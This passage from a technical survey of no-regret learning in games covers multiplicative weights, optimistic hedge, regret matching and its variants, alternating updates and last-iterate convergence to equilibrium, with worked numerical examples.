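The usual reference for this result is *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999). The result gives a short proof of von Neumann's theorem. The row player's guarantee from $\bar x_T$ is at most $\max_x \min_y x^\top A y$, and the most the column player can concede with $\bar y_T$ is at least $\min_y \max_x x^\top A y$. The two sides of the theorem therefore differ by no more than the gap between these two quantities, which shrinks to zero if both players have sublinear regret. *Game Theory,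 On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives a similar proof in which one player learns and the other always makes the most damaging reply.

### Multiplicative weights

The learner in that proof uses multiplicative weights, a rule also known as Hedge. It keeps the same running scores as fictitious play but turns them into probabilities. If $S_t(i)$ is what row $i$ would have earned in total before round $t$, the row player chooses it with probability

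$$x_t(i) = \frac{e^{\eta S_t(i)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta S_t(k)}} .$$

The column player does the same with a minus sign in the exponent. The learning rate $\eta > 0$ sets how strongly the player favours the leading actions. When it is very large, the player puts almost all its probability on the leading action, as in fictitious play. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the rule as a soft version of fictitious play. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the scores after nine rounds were 2 for rock, −4 for paper and 2 for scissors, and fictitious play chose rock with certainty. With $\eta = 0.1$, multiplicative weights would choose rock and scissors 39% of the time each and paper 22%.

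We can bound the regret by tracking the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{\eta S_t(i)}$, assuming that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player has $d$ actions.

1. Before the first round every score is 0, so the total weight is $d$.
2. In each round, $\ln W_t$ rises by at most $\eta$ times the player's expected payoff, plus $\eta^2/8$. This step is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables.
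3. At the end, the total weight is at least the weight of the best action, so its logarithm is at least $\eta$ times that action's score.

Combining the three steps gives

$$\mathrm{Reg} \le \frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, and the second is the regret from overreacting. They are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln d / T}$, where the bound is $\sqrt{(T/2) \ln d}$. Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound was about twice as large.

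With ten actions per player and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.043 and each player's regret is at most about 107. The gap of the average strategies is therefore at most 215/10,000, or about 0.021. About 46,000 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.01, whereas fictitious play with random noise had an even chance of reaching that gap after 172,000. The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of actions, and 138,000 are enough for 1,000 actions per player.

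### Why a steady opponent makes faster learning possible

No rule can do much better than multiplicative weights against arbitrary payoffs. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the standard argument. If a fair coin decides whether each action pays 0 or 1 in each round, any learner earns $T/2$ on average over $T$ rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the action that turns out best earns about 77 more than that on average. When the number of actions $d$ and the number of rounds are both large, this lead approaches $\sqrt{(T/2) \ln d}$, which is exactly the regret bound for multiplicative weights.

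A column player could create these payoffs by picking a column at random each round from a matrix with 1,024 columns, one for each pattern of ten zeros and ones. But if the column player uses multiplicative weights, its probabilities can shift by only about $\eta/4$ in total per round, so none of the row player's expected payoffs can change by more than that. With $\eta = 0.043$, the limit is about 0.011, so each round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's.

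Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim were the first to exploit this, in *Near-optimal no-regret algorithms for zero-sum games* (2015, first published in 2011). Their rule has average regret of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ against an adversary and $(\ln T)/T$ when both players use it. But it requires the players to interleave different kinds of rounds without communicating, and Daskalakis et al. asked whether a simple rule could do as well.

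Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, found one. The player uses multiplicative weights but counts the latest payoff vector twice:

$$x_t(i) \propto e^{\eta \left( S_t(i) + (A y_{t-1})_i \right)} .$$

This optimistic update rule is now called Optimistic Hedge. If both players follow it, the gap of their average strategies is of order $(\ln m + \ln n)/T$ for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns.

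Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, isolated the property behind the faster rate. For Optimistic Hedge it takes the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} \le \frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \eta \sum_t \lVert A y_t - A y_{t-1} \rVert_\infty^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta} \sum_t \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_1^2 .$$

The first sum adds up the squares of the largest payoff change in each round, so it is small if the opponent moves slowly. The second sum measures how much the row player moved, and lowers the bound. Researchers call this an RVU bound, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". Plain multiplicative weights lacks it, because the middle term in its regret bound depends on the size of the payoffs, not on how much they change.

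Each player's movement raises the other's bound and lowers its own. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no entry of $A y_t$ can change by more than the column player's strategy does, so the row player's middle term is at most $\eta \sum_t \lVert y_t - y_{t-1} \rVert_1^2$. The column player's bound contains the same sum with the factor $-1/(4\eta)$. If $\eta \le 1/2$, the negative term is at least as large as the positive one. Adding the two bounds with $\eta = 1/2$ then leaves

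$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}} \le 4 \ln d , \qquad \mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \le \frac{4 \ln d}{T} .$$

For ten actions, the sum of the regrets never exceeds 9.2, however long the players continue. After 10,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.0009, compared with 0.021 for plain multiplicative weights. It takes 921 rounds to bring the gap down to 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues note that plain averages of the strategies cannot converge faster than $1/T$ in the worst case.

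### Regret matching

Solvers for large games such as poker mostly use a different family of rules. In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, the player keeps a running total of each action's advantage over the strategy it actually played:

$$U_{t+1}(i) = U_t(i) + (A y_t)_i - x_t^\top A y_t .$$

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to the positive part of that action's total regret. If no total is positive, the player may use any strategy, and usually chooses all actions with equal probability. The largest total after the last round is the player's external regret.

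In rock-paper-scissors, after the nine drawn rounds above, the total regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 2, −4 and 2, so regret matching would play rock and scissors half the time each and never play paper.

*Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives the classical proof of the regret bound for regret matching. The proof tracks half the sum of the squares of the positive regret totals. To first order, this quantity doesn't change from round to round, because the strategy is proportional to the positive totals and the average advantage under the player's own strategy is zero. The remaining second-order term is at most $d/2$ per round when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{dT}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 316, about three times the bound for multiplicative weights, and the ratio grows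 with the number of actions.

Regret matching has practical advantages that the bound does not reflect. It has no learning rate to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves its strategies unchanged. Both properties help counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many poker programs, because it runs a separate learner at each decision point and the payoffs may differ in scale between points.

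Regret matching plus changes one step. After every round it resets negative totals to zero:

$$Q_{t+1}(i) = \max\{0,\; Q_t(i) + (A y_t)_i - x_t^\top A y_t\} .$$

Over the same nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors, its totals would be 5, 0 and 3. If the opponent then returned to rock, paper's total would become positive after one round. Under ordinary regret matching, this would take three rounds because paper's total would start at −4.

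Predictive regret matching plus counts the latest advantages twice when it computes the next strategy, as Optimistic Hedge does with payoffs. But the same argument for a $1/T$ rate doesn't directly apply, because the size of the player's steps depends on its totals. If two actions each have a total of 20, adding 1 to the first raises its probability from 50% to 51%. If each has a total of 2, the same addition raises it to 60%. A player whose totals shrink therefore makes larger moves, and the opponent's payoffs become harder to predict.

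*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) solves this by adjusting the updates so that the Euclidean norm of the totals never falls. This gives an inequality much like the RVU bound and a convergence rate of $1/T$, still without a learning rate.

### Taking turns

So far both players have updated at the same time, but in most practical solvers they alternate. The row player chooses $x_t$, the column player sees it and replies with $y_t$, and the row player responds to $y_t$ in the next round.

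Alternation breaks the identity that linked regret to the gap. The row player's regret compares $x_t$ with other replies to $y_t$, but when the column player learns from $x_t$ it is still playing $y_{t-1}$. The payoffs no longer cancel, and Nguyen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}} = T \cdot \mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) - \sum_t x_t^\top A (y_t - y_{t-1}) .$$

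The extra sum can have either sign. Suppose that two players of matching pennies take turns and each always makes the best reply to the coin it has just seen. The row player matches the column player's coin, the column player turns its coin over, and so on. Each player's regret grows by about 1 per round, although their average strategies are in exact equilibrium, since both show heads half the time. If each instead makes the worst reply, both regrets fall by 1 per round and the averages are still in equilibrium. So with alternation, regret alone doesn't determine how good the average strategies are.

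Whenever the column player's update reduces its loss against $x_t$, the corresponding term of the sum is negative, which makes the gap smaller than the regrets alone would imply. A rigorous proof has to bound the whole sum, because a learner may respond badly in some rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues use a different measure, alternating regret, which counts each strategy twice because the row player uses both $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ against $y_t$. The two players' alternating regrets add up to $2T$ times the gap, up to a difference between the first and last payoffs of at most the range of the matrix. The paper proves an RVU-type bound for alternating regret and uses it to derive a $1/T$ rate for two versions of predictive regret matching plus. One is the version whose totals never shrink. The other allows its totals to shrink and adds only half of the latest advantages as its forecast.

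One half is the only fixed multiple of the forecast that satisfies the inequality for every bounded sequence of payoffs. The standard version, which uses the full forecast, is among the best performers in practice, but no one has proved that its averages converge in general when the players alternate. They may still converge, because the payoffs that violate the inequality may never arise in self-play.

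### Each player's own regret

A bound on the sum of the regrets does not always bound each player's regret, since one player could have a regret of 1,000 and the other −995. In a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates, however, the RVU bound can rule this out. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves the key step, that the players' total squared movement is finite.

With $\eta = 1/4$, for example, adding the two players' RVU bounds shows that the sum of their regrets is at most $8 \ln d$ minus three quarters of the total squared movement. That sum can't be negative, so the total squared movement is at most $10.7 \ln d$. Substituting this into one player's bound gives a regret of at most $6.7 \ln d$ after any number of rounds, or about 15 with ten actions.

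Games with more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, are harder because the sum of the regrets can be negative. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) handles this by reducing a player's learning rate when its regret becomes too negative, which brings each player's regret down to order $\log T$. In 2026 two groups independently removed the dependence on $T$. One group, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, forecast the next payoffs from a chain of moving averages with as many links as there are players (*Constant Individual Regret in General Games*).

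Soleymani and Piliouras then reached a much smaller constant with a forecast based only on the previous round. The table shows the progress for $n$ players with up to $d$ actions each, who all use the same rule and see their full payoff vectors. It omits constant factors.

| Rule | Year of the bound | Each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1990s | $\sqrt{T \log d}$ |
| Optimistic rules of Syrgkanis and colleagues | 2015 | $\sqrt{n}\, \log d \cdot T^{1/4}$ |
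| Optimistic Hedge, sharper analysis | 2021 | $n \log d \cdot \log^4 T$ |
| Cautious Optimism | 2025 | $n \log^2 d \cdot \log T$ |
| Chain of moving averages | 2026 | $n^{21} \log^4 d$ |
| Multiplicatively Optimistic Regret Matching | 2026 | $\sqrt{n}\, \log d$ |

The last rule modifies regret matching. It gives each action a positive weight that rises with its running total, then multiplies that weight by $1 + 4\eta a$, where $a$ is the action's advantage in the previous round. In a two-player game this changes a weight by at most 9%. If the advantages stayed the same from the previous round to the current one, the correction would turn the first-order term in the regret-matching proof, which is normally zero, into a gain larger than the second-order loss. The remaining error depends on how much the advantages changed, and thus on how much the opponents changed their strategies.

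The exact bound is $96\sqrt{n}\,(2 + \ln d)$, which is 584 for two players with ten actions each. The bound for multiplicative weights exceeds this only after about 300,000 rounds, and Optimistic Hedge guarantees 15 in a zero-sum game, so 584 is nearly forty times larger. The recent work therefore adds little for two-player zero-sum games, which already had constant bounds, but it extends them to general games. In general games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such an equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

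### When the opponent leaves the agreed rule

A constant learning rate is safe only if the opponent also moves slowly. Against an opponent that can change every payoff from 0 to 1 and back, the RVU bound with $\eta = 1/2$ allows a regret of $2 \ln d + T/2$, which grows linearly in $T$ and so is hardly a guarantee. A player that wants both fast convergence and protection against such an opponent must detect when its forecasts fail and then lower its learning rate.

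Rakhlin and Sridharan lower the learning rate as the payoff changes accumulate. The player's regret is then of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$ at worst, and less against an opponent that deviates gently. For example, if the opponent uses plain multiplicative weights with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the player's regret is only of order $\log T$. However, the gap when both players cooperate is larger by a factor of $\log T$.

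Syrgkanis and colleagues achieve something similar for any rule with an RVU bound. The player sets a budget for the total squared change in its payoffs. When the total exceeds the budget, the player doubles the budget, lowers the learning rate and restarts the rule. Up to logarithmic factors, the player's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ against any opponent, and the sum of the players' regrets is at most a constant when everyone follows the rule.

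Other methods protect against an opponent who departs from the rule, with less loss of speed in self-play. *Let's be Honest* (2018) combines a fast rule with a robust one through a signalling scheme. Regret is of order $\log T$ with an honest opponent and $\sqrt{T}$ with a dishonest one, and in the honest case the payoffs approach the value of the game at a rate of $1/T$. Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard that lowers the learning rate only if the player's totals grow beyond what self-play allows, so it is never triggered when everyone follows the rule.

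Their constants are large, however. Against an arbitrary opponent the bound is $96\sqrt{n}\,(2+\ln d) + 21\sqrt{T(2+\ln d)}$. In the example with two players, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is about 4,900, nearly half the most a player could lose. The bound for plain multiplicative weights is 107. A player who doubts that the opponent will cooperate, and who has only thousands of rounds, has a better guarantee from plain multiplicative weights.

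Nash regret never exceeds external regret, so a player who uses multiplicative weights in the example falls short of the value of the game by at most 0.011 per round, whatever the opponent does. But the player's average strategy may be far from equilibrium, because multiplicative weights, like Exp3 in the earlier example, can drift towards always playing rock against a weak opponent.

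## Do the strategies the players actually use settle down?

The guarantees so far cover average strategies. The strategies the players actually use can still circle the equilibrium forever, as they do for the coin-turning players in matching pennies and under the most common learning rules. Small changes to the rules can make these strategies converge too, but the speed depends on the change and often on the game.

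### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

In matching pennies, one number describes each player's strategy. Let $x$ be the row player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for the column player. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, the row player's expected payoff is $xy$, and the equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

Suppose both players change their numbers at the same time, each in the direction that improves its own payoff, with step size $\eta$:

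$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t , \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t .$$

When we square these two equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2) .$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is about 0.5% per step, or a factor of 1.64 after 100 steps. A smaller $\eta$ slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

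The players' average strategies stay much closer to equilibrium. Suppose the row player starts by showing heads 75% of the time and the column player mixes evenly. After 63 steps, the strategies have circled the equilibrium once, and the row player shows heads 84% of the time. Averaged over those steps, however, the row player has shown heads 50% of the time and the column player 51.5%.

After about 140 steps, the spiral reaches the edge, where one player uses only one side of its coin. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that in games with two actions per player, both players mix in only finitely many rounds of gradient play with a fixed step size. Regret still grows more slowly than $T$, so the average strategies converge even though the strategies themselves stay near the edge.

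If the players take turns, so that the column player responds to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$, play stops drifting outward but doesn't converge. It stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium.

### Multiplicative weights and recurrence

Multiplicative weights has the same problem. The natural measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the row player is

$$\mathrm{KL}(x^*, x) = \sum_i x^*_i \ln \frac{x^*_i}{x_i} .$$

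The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(x^* \,\|\, x)$ measures how far a player's strategy $x$ is from the equilibrium strategy $x^*$. It is zero when $x = x^*$ and grows without limit as the probability of an action that the equilibrium uses approaches zero. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that if both players use multiplicative weights and the game has an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions, the sum of the players' KL divergences from it never falls. Play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero.

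Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, found the same result independently and gave a short proof. Over one round, the change in each player's divergence has a part proportional to $\eta$ and a part proportional to $\eta^2$. The parts proportional to $\eta$ add up to $\eta(x^\top A y^* - x^{*\top} A y)$. Both payoffs in this expression equal the value of the game, because every action earns the value against an interior equilibrium strategy, so the sum is zero. What remains is, for small $\eta$, about

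$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \Big( \mathrm{Var}_x(Ay) + \mathrm{Var}_y(A^\top x) \Big) ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_x(Ay)$ is the variance of the row player's payoffs when it draws its action from $x$. A variance can't be negative, and these are both zero only at equilibrium. If the row player shows heads 60% of the time, the column player mixes evenly and $\eta = 0.1$, the divergence is 0.0204 and rises by about 0.0002, or 1%, in one round.

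Play doesn't settle at the boundary either. Cheung showed that, if the equilibrium is unique and interior and $\eta$ is small enough, at least two of the probabilities keep swinging between a fixed positive level and values arbitrarily close to zero. Smaller steps don't prevent this, because the second-order terms accumulate however small $\eta$ is. Bailey and Piliouras extended their result to step sizes that decrease over time and to other regularised rules.

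The outward drift vanishes as the step size $\eta$ goes to zero, because one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps and each adds an amount of order $\eta^2$, for a total of order $\eta$. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies this continuous-time limit for follow the regularised leader, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Under these rules, a player chooses the strategy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions.

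"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proves that, in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every path of continuous-time learning returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the actions' total payoffs instead of the strategies. The motion preserves volume in that space, so a small ball of starting points can never shrink to a point. A conserved quantity keeps the paths from escaping to infinity. For multiplicative weights, this quantity is the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the players' current strategies, up to a constant. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every path returns.

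If there is no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that neither player randomises. Each player's regret still stays below a constant for all time, whatever the opponent does, so low regret doesn't indicate whether play settles.

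### Steps that damp the rotation

The players in the $xy$ example spiral outwards because each responds to where the opponent is, while the opponent is already moving. In the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, each player first takes a tentative step and observes the payoffs there. It then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using those payoffs:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta (y_t - \eta x_t) , \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta (x_t + \eta y_t) .$$

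The new terms, $-\eta^2 x_t$ and $-\eta^2 y_t$, pull both players towards the equilibrium. Each step now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, which is below 1 whenever $\eta < 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times the starting distance, whereas plain gradient steps multiplied it by 1.64.

The extragradient method needs two payoff evaluations per round. The optimistic gradient method, which Leonid Popov published in 1980, needs only one because it uses the previous round to forecast the next, as Optimistic Hedge does to lower regret:

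$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta (2 y_t - y_{t-1}) , \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta (2 x_t - x_{t-1}) .$$

Since $y_t - y_{t-1}$ is close to $-\eta x_t$, the forecast adds almost the same inward pull. For $\eta \le 1/2$, the distance eventually shrinks per step by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2}}{2}} ,$$

which with $\eta = 0.1$ again gives about 0.61 after 100 steps. The fastest rate is at $\eta = 1/2$, where the factor is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Above $\eta = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ the forecast overshoots and play spirals outwards again.

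In a game with more than two actions, the players apply the same steps to their probability vectors. After each step, the player moves to the nearest valid strategy, since a gradient step may make some probabilities negative.

### Rates for every game and rates for one game

In the $xy$ example, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence. This looks much faster than the $1/T$ rate for averages, but the factor depends on the game.

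Extragradient converges linearly in every game with payoff $\sigma xy$, where $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, but a bound on the duality gap that covers all these games can shrink only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. After $T$ steps, the distance to equilibrium has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{-\eta^2 \sigma^2 T / 2}$. When $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, shrinking the distance tenfold takes about 4.6 million steps. The gap starts small in that game because the payoffs are small, so the worst case is at an intermediate $\sigma$. The gap is at least $\sigma$ times the distance, and $\sigma e^{-\eta^2\sigma^2 T/2}$ is largest at $\sigma = 1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and play starts at distance 0.5, the gap in the hardest game is still at least 0.03 after 10,000 steps (where $\sigma = 0.1$) and 0.015 after 40,000 steps (where $\sigma = 0.05$).

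A larger step size would speed up convergence in a game with uniformly small payoffs. But a bigger game can combine a strong component like $xy$ with a weak one like $0.01xy$, and the strong component limits the step size.

Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved that the last iterates of both methods converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every zero-sum matrix game, with a constant that depends on the size of the game and of its payoffs. This rate matches an earlier lower bound. Because the duality gap can rise from one step to the next, the proof needed a different quantity that never rises. They found one through a computer search for algebraic certificates. The original proof uses a polynomial identity in 27 variables, though they later simplified it.

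Earlier work gave linear rates for optimistic gradient steps, in which the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - c$ per round. But $c$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and $1/c$ may be exponentially large in the number of actions. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound is more informative until $T$ is comparable to $1/c$, but it is slower than the $1/T$ rate for the averaged strategies.

Anchored methods close that difference. They pull each step slightly back towards the starting point, by less and less over time, and their last iterate has a gap of order $1/T$. No method that uses only payoff vectors can do better in every game when the number of actions can be large. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, say it is open whether some method converges linearly at a rate that depends only on the number of actions. Their rule is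 an extragradient version of multiplicative weights, with a tentative step large enough to nearly reach a best response and a small real step. They proved that it converges linearly at a rate that depends on the game, and in their experiments it did as well as optimistic gradient steps or better. But it does not guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent.

### Rules that hold on to the past

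Optimistic Hedge has a better regret bound than optimistic gradient steps because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that its last iterate also converges, and a later analysis gave a linear rate when the equilibrium is unique. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that both the convergence rate and the length of an initial phase in that analysis depend exponentially on constants of the game.

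Many researchers expected a better analysis to remove this dependence. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that none can. They used a game with two actions per player, where $\delta$ is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 + δ | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1/2 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the column player plays left with probability $1/(1+\delta)$ and the row player plays top slightly less than half the time. In this example, $\delta = 0.01$, the learning rate is 0.1, and both players start by playing each action with equal probability.

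1. Bottom earns more than top against an even mix, so the row player moves towards bottom. Left then costs the column player less than right, so the column player moves towards left.
2. Once the column player uses left more than 99% of the time, top is the better row, but by at most 0.01 per round. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of top and bottom can therefore rise by only about 0.001 per round. If the row player's use of top has fallen to 10%, getting back to the even mix takes about 2,200 rounds. During these rounds left builds up a lead of about 500 points over right, and the column player's probability of right falls to about $e^{-50}$.
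3. When the row player passes its equilibrium mix, right becomes the better column. But the column player's strategy depends on the total lead, which takes as long to disappear as it took to build. The row player meanwhile keeps moving towards top and reaches about 90%. The column player is still playing left, and the duality gap is about 0.4.

The process then repeats in smaller and smaller loops, so play eventually converges. Cai and colleagues had to use 1,000 digits of precision to simulate it correctly. They proved that for every small enough $\delta$, the gap exceeds a fixed constant in some round after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$. So no bound on the gap that depends only on $T$ and the number of actions can shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

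Optimistic gradient steps do not have this problem. Once an action's probability reaches zero, it stays there while the action keeps losing. The rule forgets the past in the sense that it does not record how much the action has lost in total, so the probability starts to rise almost at once when the payoffs reverse. This depends on how the rule stores its history rather than on its penalty, because an optimistic rule that keeps running totals also fails on this game, even with the same squared-distance penalty as gradient steps.

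The theorem covers fixed learning rates. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing rates are no better, since slower learning would keep players trapped for longer. The results of their simulations are consistent with this.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, measured how quickly Optimistic Hedge approaches the equilibrium at each point. For games with an interior equilibrium and a small enough learning rate, the KL divergence falls in every round by between 1/20 and 5/4 of

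$$\eta^2 \Big( \mathrm{Var}_x(Ay) + \mathrm{Var}_y(A^\top x) \Big) .$$

Plain multiplicative weights raises the divergence in proportion to this same quantity. The formula also explains the slow phase in the game above. Near a pure strategy there is hardly any progress, because an action with probability $e^{-50}$ adds almost nothing to the variance, however much better its payoff is.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues derived a linear convergence rate for games with a unique interior equilibrium. The constant in this rate shrinks exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. They also found games with two actions per player where convergence is nearly as slow. If the number of rounds grows as $e^{1/\delta}$, reducing the smallest probability from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies that number by about 22,000.

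The results for the best iterate are mixed. In games with two actions per player and an interior equilibrium, if both players start by mixing their actions evenly, some round among the first $T$ has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. But nearly unexploitable strategies can still be far from the equilibrium. For every $T$ there is a game in which the two players' total variation distances from the equilibrium add up to at least 1/3 in each of the first $T$ rounds. A player's total variation distance measures how much probability that player has in the wrong place.

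### Playing the average

Players can also make the strategies they use converge by playing their averages. This is easy if they know which round is last, because they can run any low-regret rule and switch to their averages in that round. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* shows how they can play averages in every round without communicating.

Each player runs a learning rule privately and plays the average of all the strategies that the rule has proposed so far. The difficulty is that the rule needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's latest proposal $y_t$, and the player observes payoffs against the opponent's average $\bar y_t$. But payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the player can recover the missing vector:

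$$A y_t = t \, A \bar y_t - \sum_{k<t} A y_k .$$

Suppose the opponent's rule in rock-paper-scissors proposes rock and then paper. In round 1, the opponent plays rock, and the row player's payoffs for rock, paper and scissors are (0, 1, −1). In round 2, the opponent plays half rock and half paper, and the payoffs are (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Doubling the second vector and subtracting the first gives (−1, 0, 1), the row player's payoffs against paper.

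Both private rules therefore receive exactly the feedback they would have received if the players had used the proposals themselves, so the strategies in use are the averages of ordinary self-play. With Optimistic Hedge as the private rule and $d$ actions per player, the gap in every round $T$ is at most $4 \ln d / T$, the bound derived earlier for its averages. Earlier anchored methods also achieved a $1/T$ rate, but with a constant that grows polynomially in $d$, not logarithmically. Each player's regret against the best action of each separate round, a much harder comparison than external regret, is at most of order $\log d \cdot \log T$.

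This result limits the scope of the forgetting theorem, because the players keep their whole history and their current strategies still converge at a rate that holds in every game. A long memory alone is therefore not enough to make convergence slow. In the game above, the column player's strategy was an almost pure response to a running total, and averaging makes such responses less extreme.

The method has three drawbacks. Averages can't in general converge faster than $1/T$, so the players lose the linear convergence that optimistic gradient steps achieve in easy games such as matching pennies. The recovery step requires the opponent to follow the same scheme, though a player can monitor its regret and switch to a standard rule if the regret exceeds what self-play allows. The recovery step also multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by $t$, so learning from the payoffs of single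 actions is much slower.

### The last iterate of regret matching

The last iterate of regret matching is harder to analyze because its step sizes depend on the regrets it has accumulated. Regret matching plus and its predictive version both fail to converge on a game with three actions per player when the players update simultaneously. They do converge when the equilibrium is strict, meaning that either player would lose by changing strategy alone. Smoothed versions that occasionally restart converge linearly, but they have a step size to tune, which regret matching does not.

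The version whose totals never shrink in norm behaves better. Li and Huang studied an extragradient form of it, which evaluates payoffs twice per round, in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026). Larger totals mean smaller steps, so the players would eventually stop moving if the norm grew forever. Li and Huang proved that in every game the norm rises to a finite limit, so the step size settles at a positive value. The strategies then converge to a single equilibrium, even if the game has several.

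Near a unique equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse, the rule drops the unused actions after one round and then behaves like extragradient steps in the $xy$ example. Convergence is linear if the limiting step size times the largest singular value of the payoffs among the actions in use is less than 1. A singular value plays the role of $\sigma$ in the payoff $\sigma xy$. In 184 of 216 random games, the run came close enough to its limit to measure this product, and it was below 1 in all 184. Nobody has proved that the step size always settles below the threshold, so the theorem is conditional.

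*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies the version with one evaluation per round. When the players update simultaneously, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{3}$ and the fastest contraction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ per round, the same values as for optimistic gradient steps on $xy$. When the players take turns, the threshold rises to 2/3, and for small steps convergence is about twice as fast. Among 240 random games, 16 alternating runs settled between the two thresholds. When Li and Huang restarted play there, it converged when the players took turns and moved away when they updated simultaneously. Without tuning, the rule reached a median of 72% of the speed of optimistic gradient steps with a hand-tuned step size.

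The order of play can affect whether the strategies converge. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a game in which regret matching plus with half of the usual forecast converges to an equilibrium if the players take turns. If they update simultaneously from the same start, the duality gap stays above a positive constant. The table summarises what is known about the last iterate.

| Version of regret matching plus | Simultaneous updates | Taking turns |
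|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | Fails on a three-action game | No guarantee known |
| Half forecast | Fails on a specific game | Converges to one equilibrium |
| Totals never shrink, one evaluation | Gap tends to zero; linear near a suitable equilibrium if the step settles below 0.58 | Converges to one equilibrium; linear near a suitable equilibrium if the step settles below 0.67 |
| Totals never shrink, two evaluations | Converges to one equilibrium; linear near a suitable equilibrium if the step settles below 1 | Not analysed |

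For the two versions that converge under alternation, Nguyen and colleagues also proved that the best of the first $T$ strategy pairs has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. That bound holds at any distance from equilibrium, while the linear rates don't cover the time the players take to get close.

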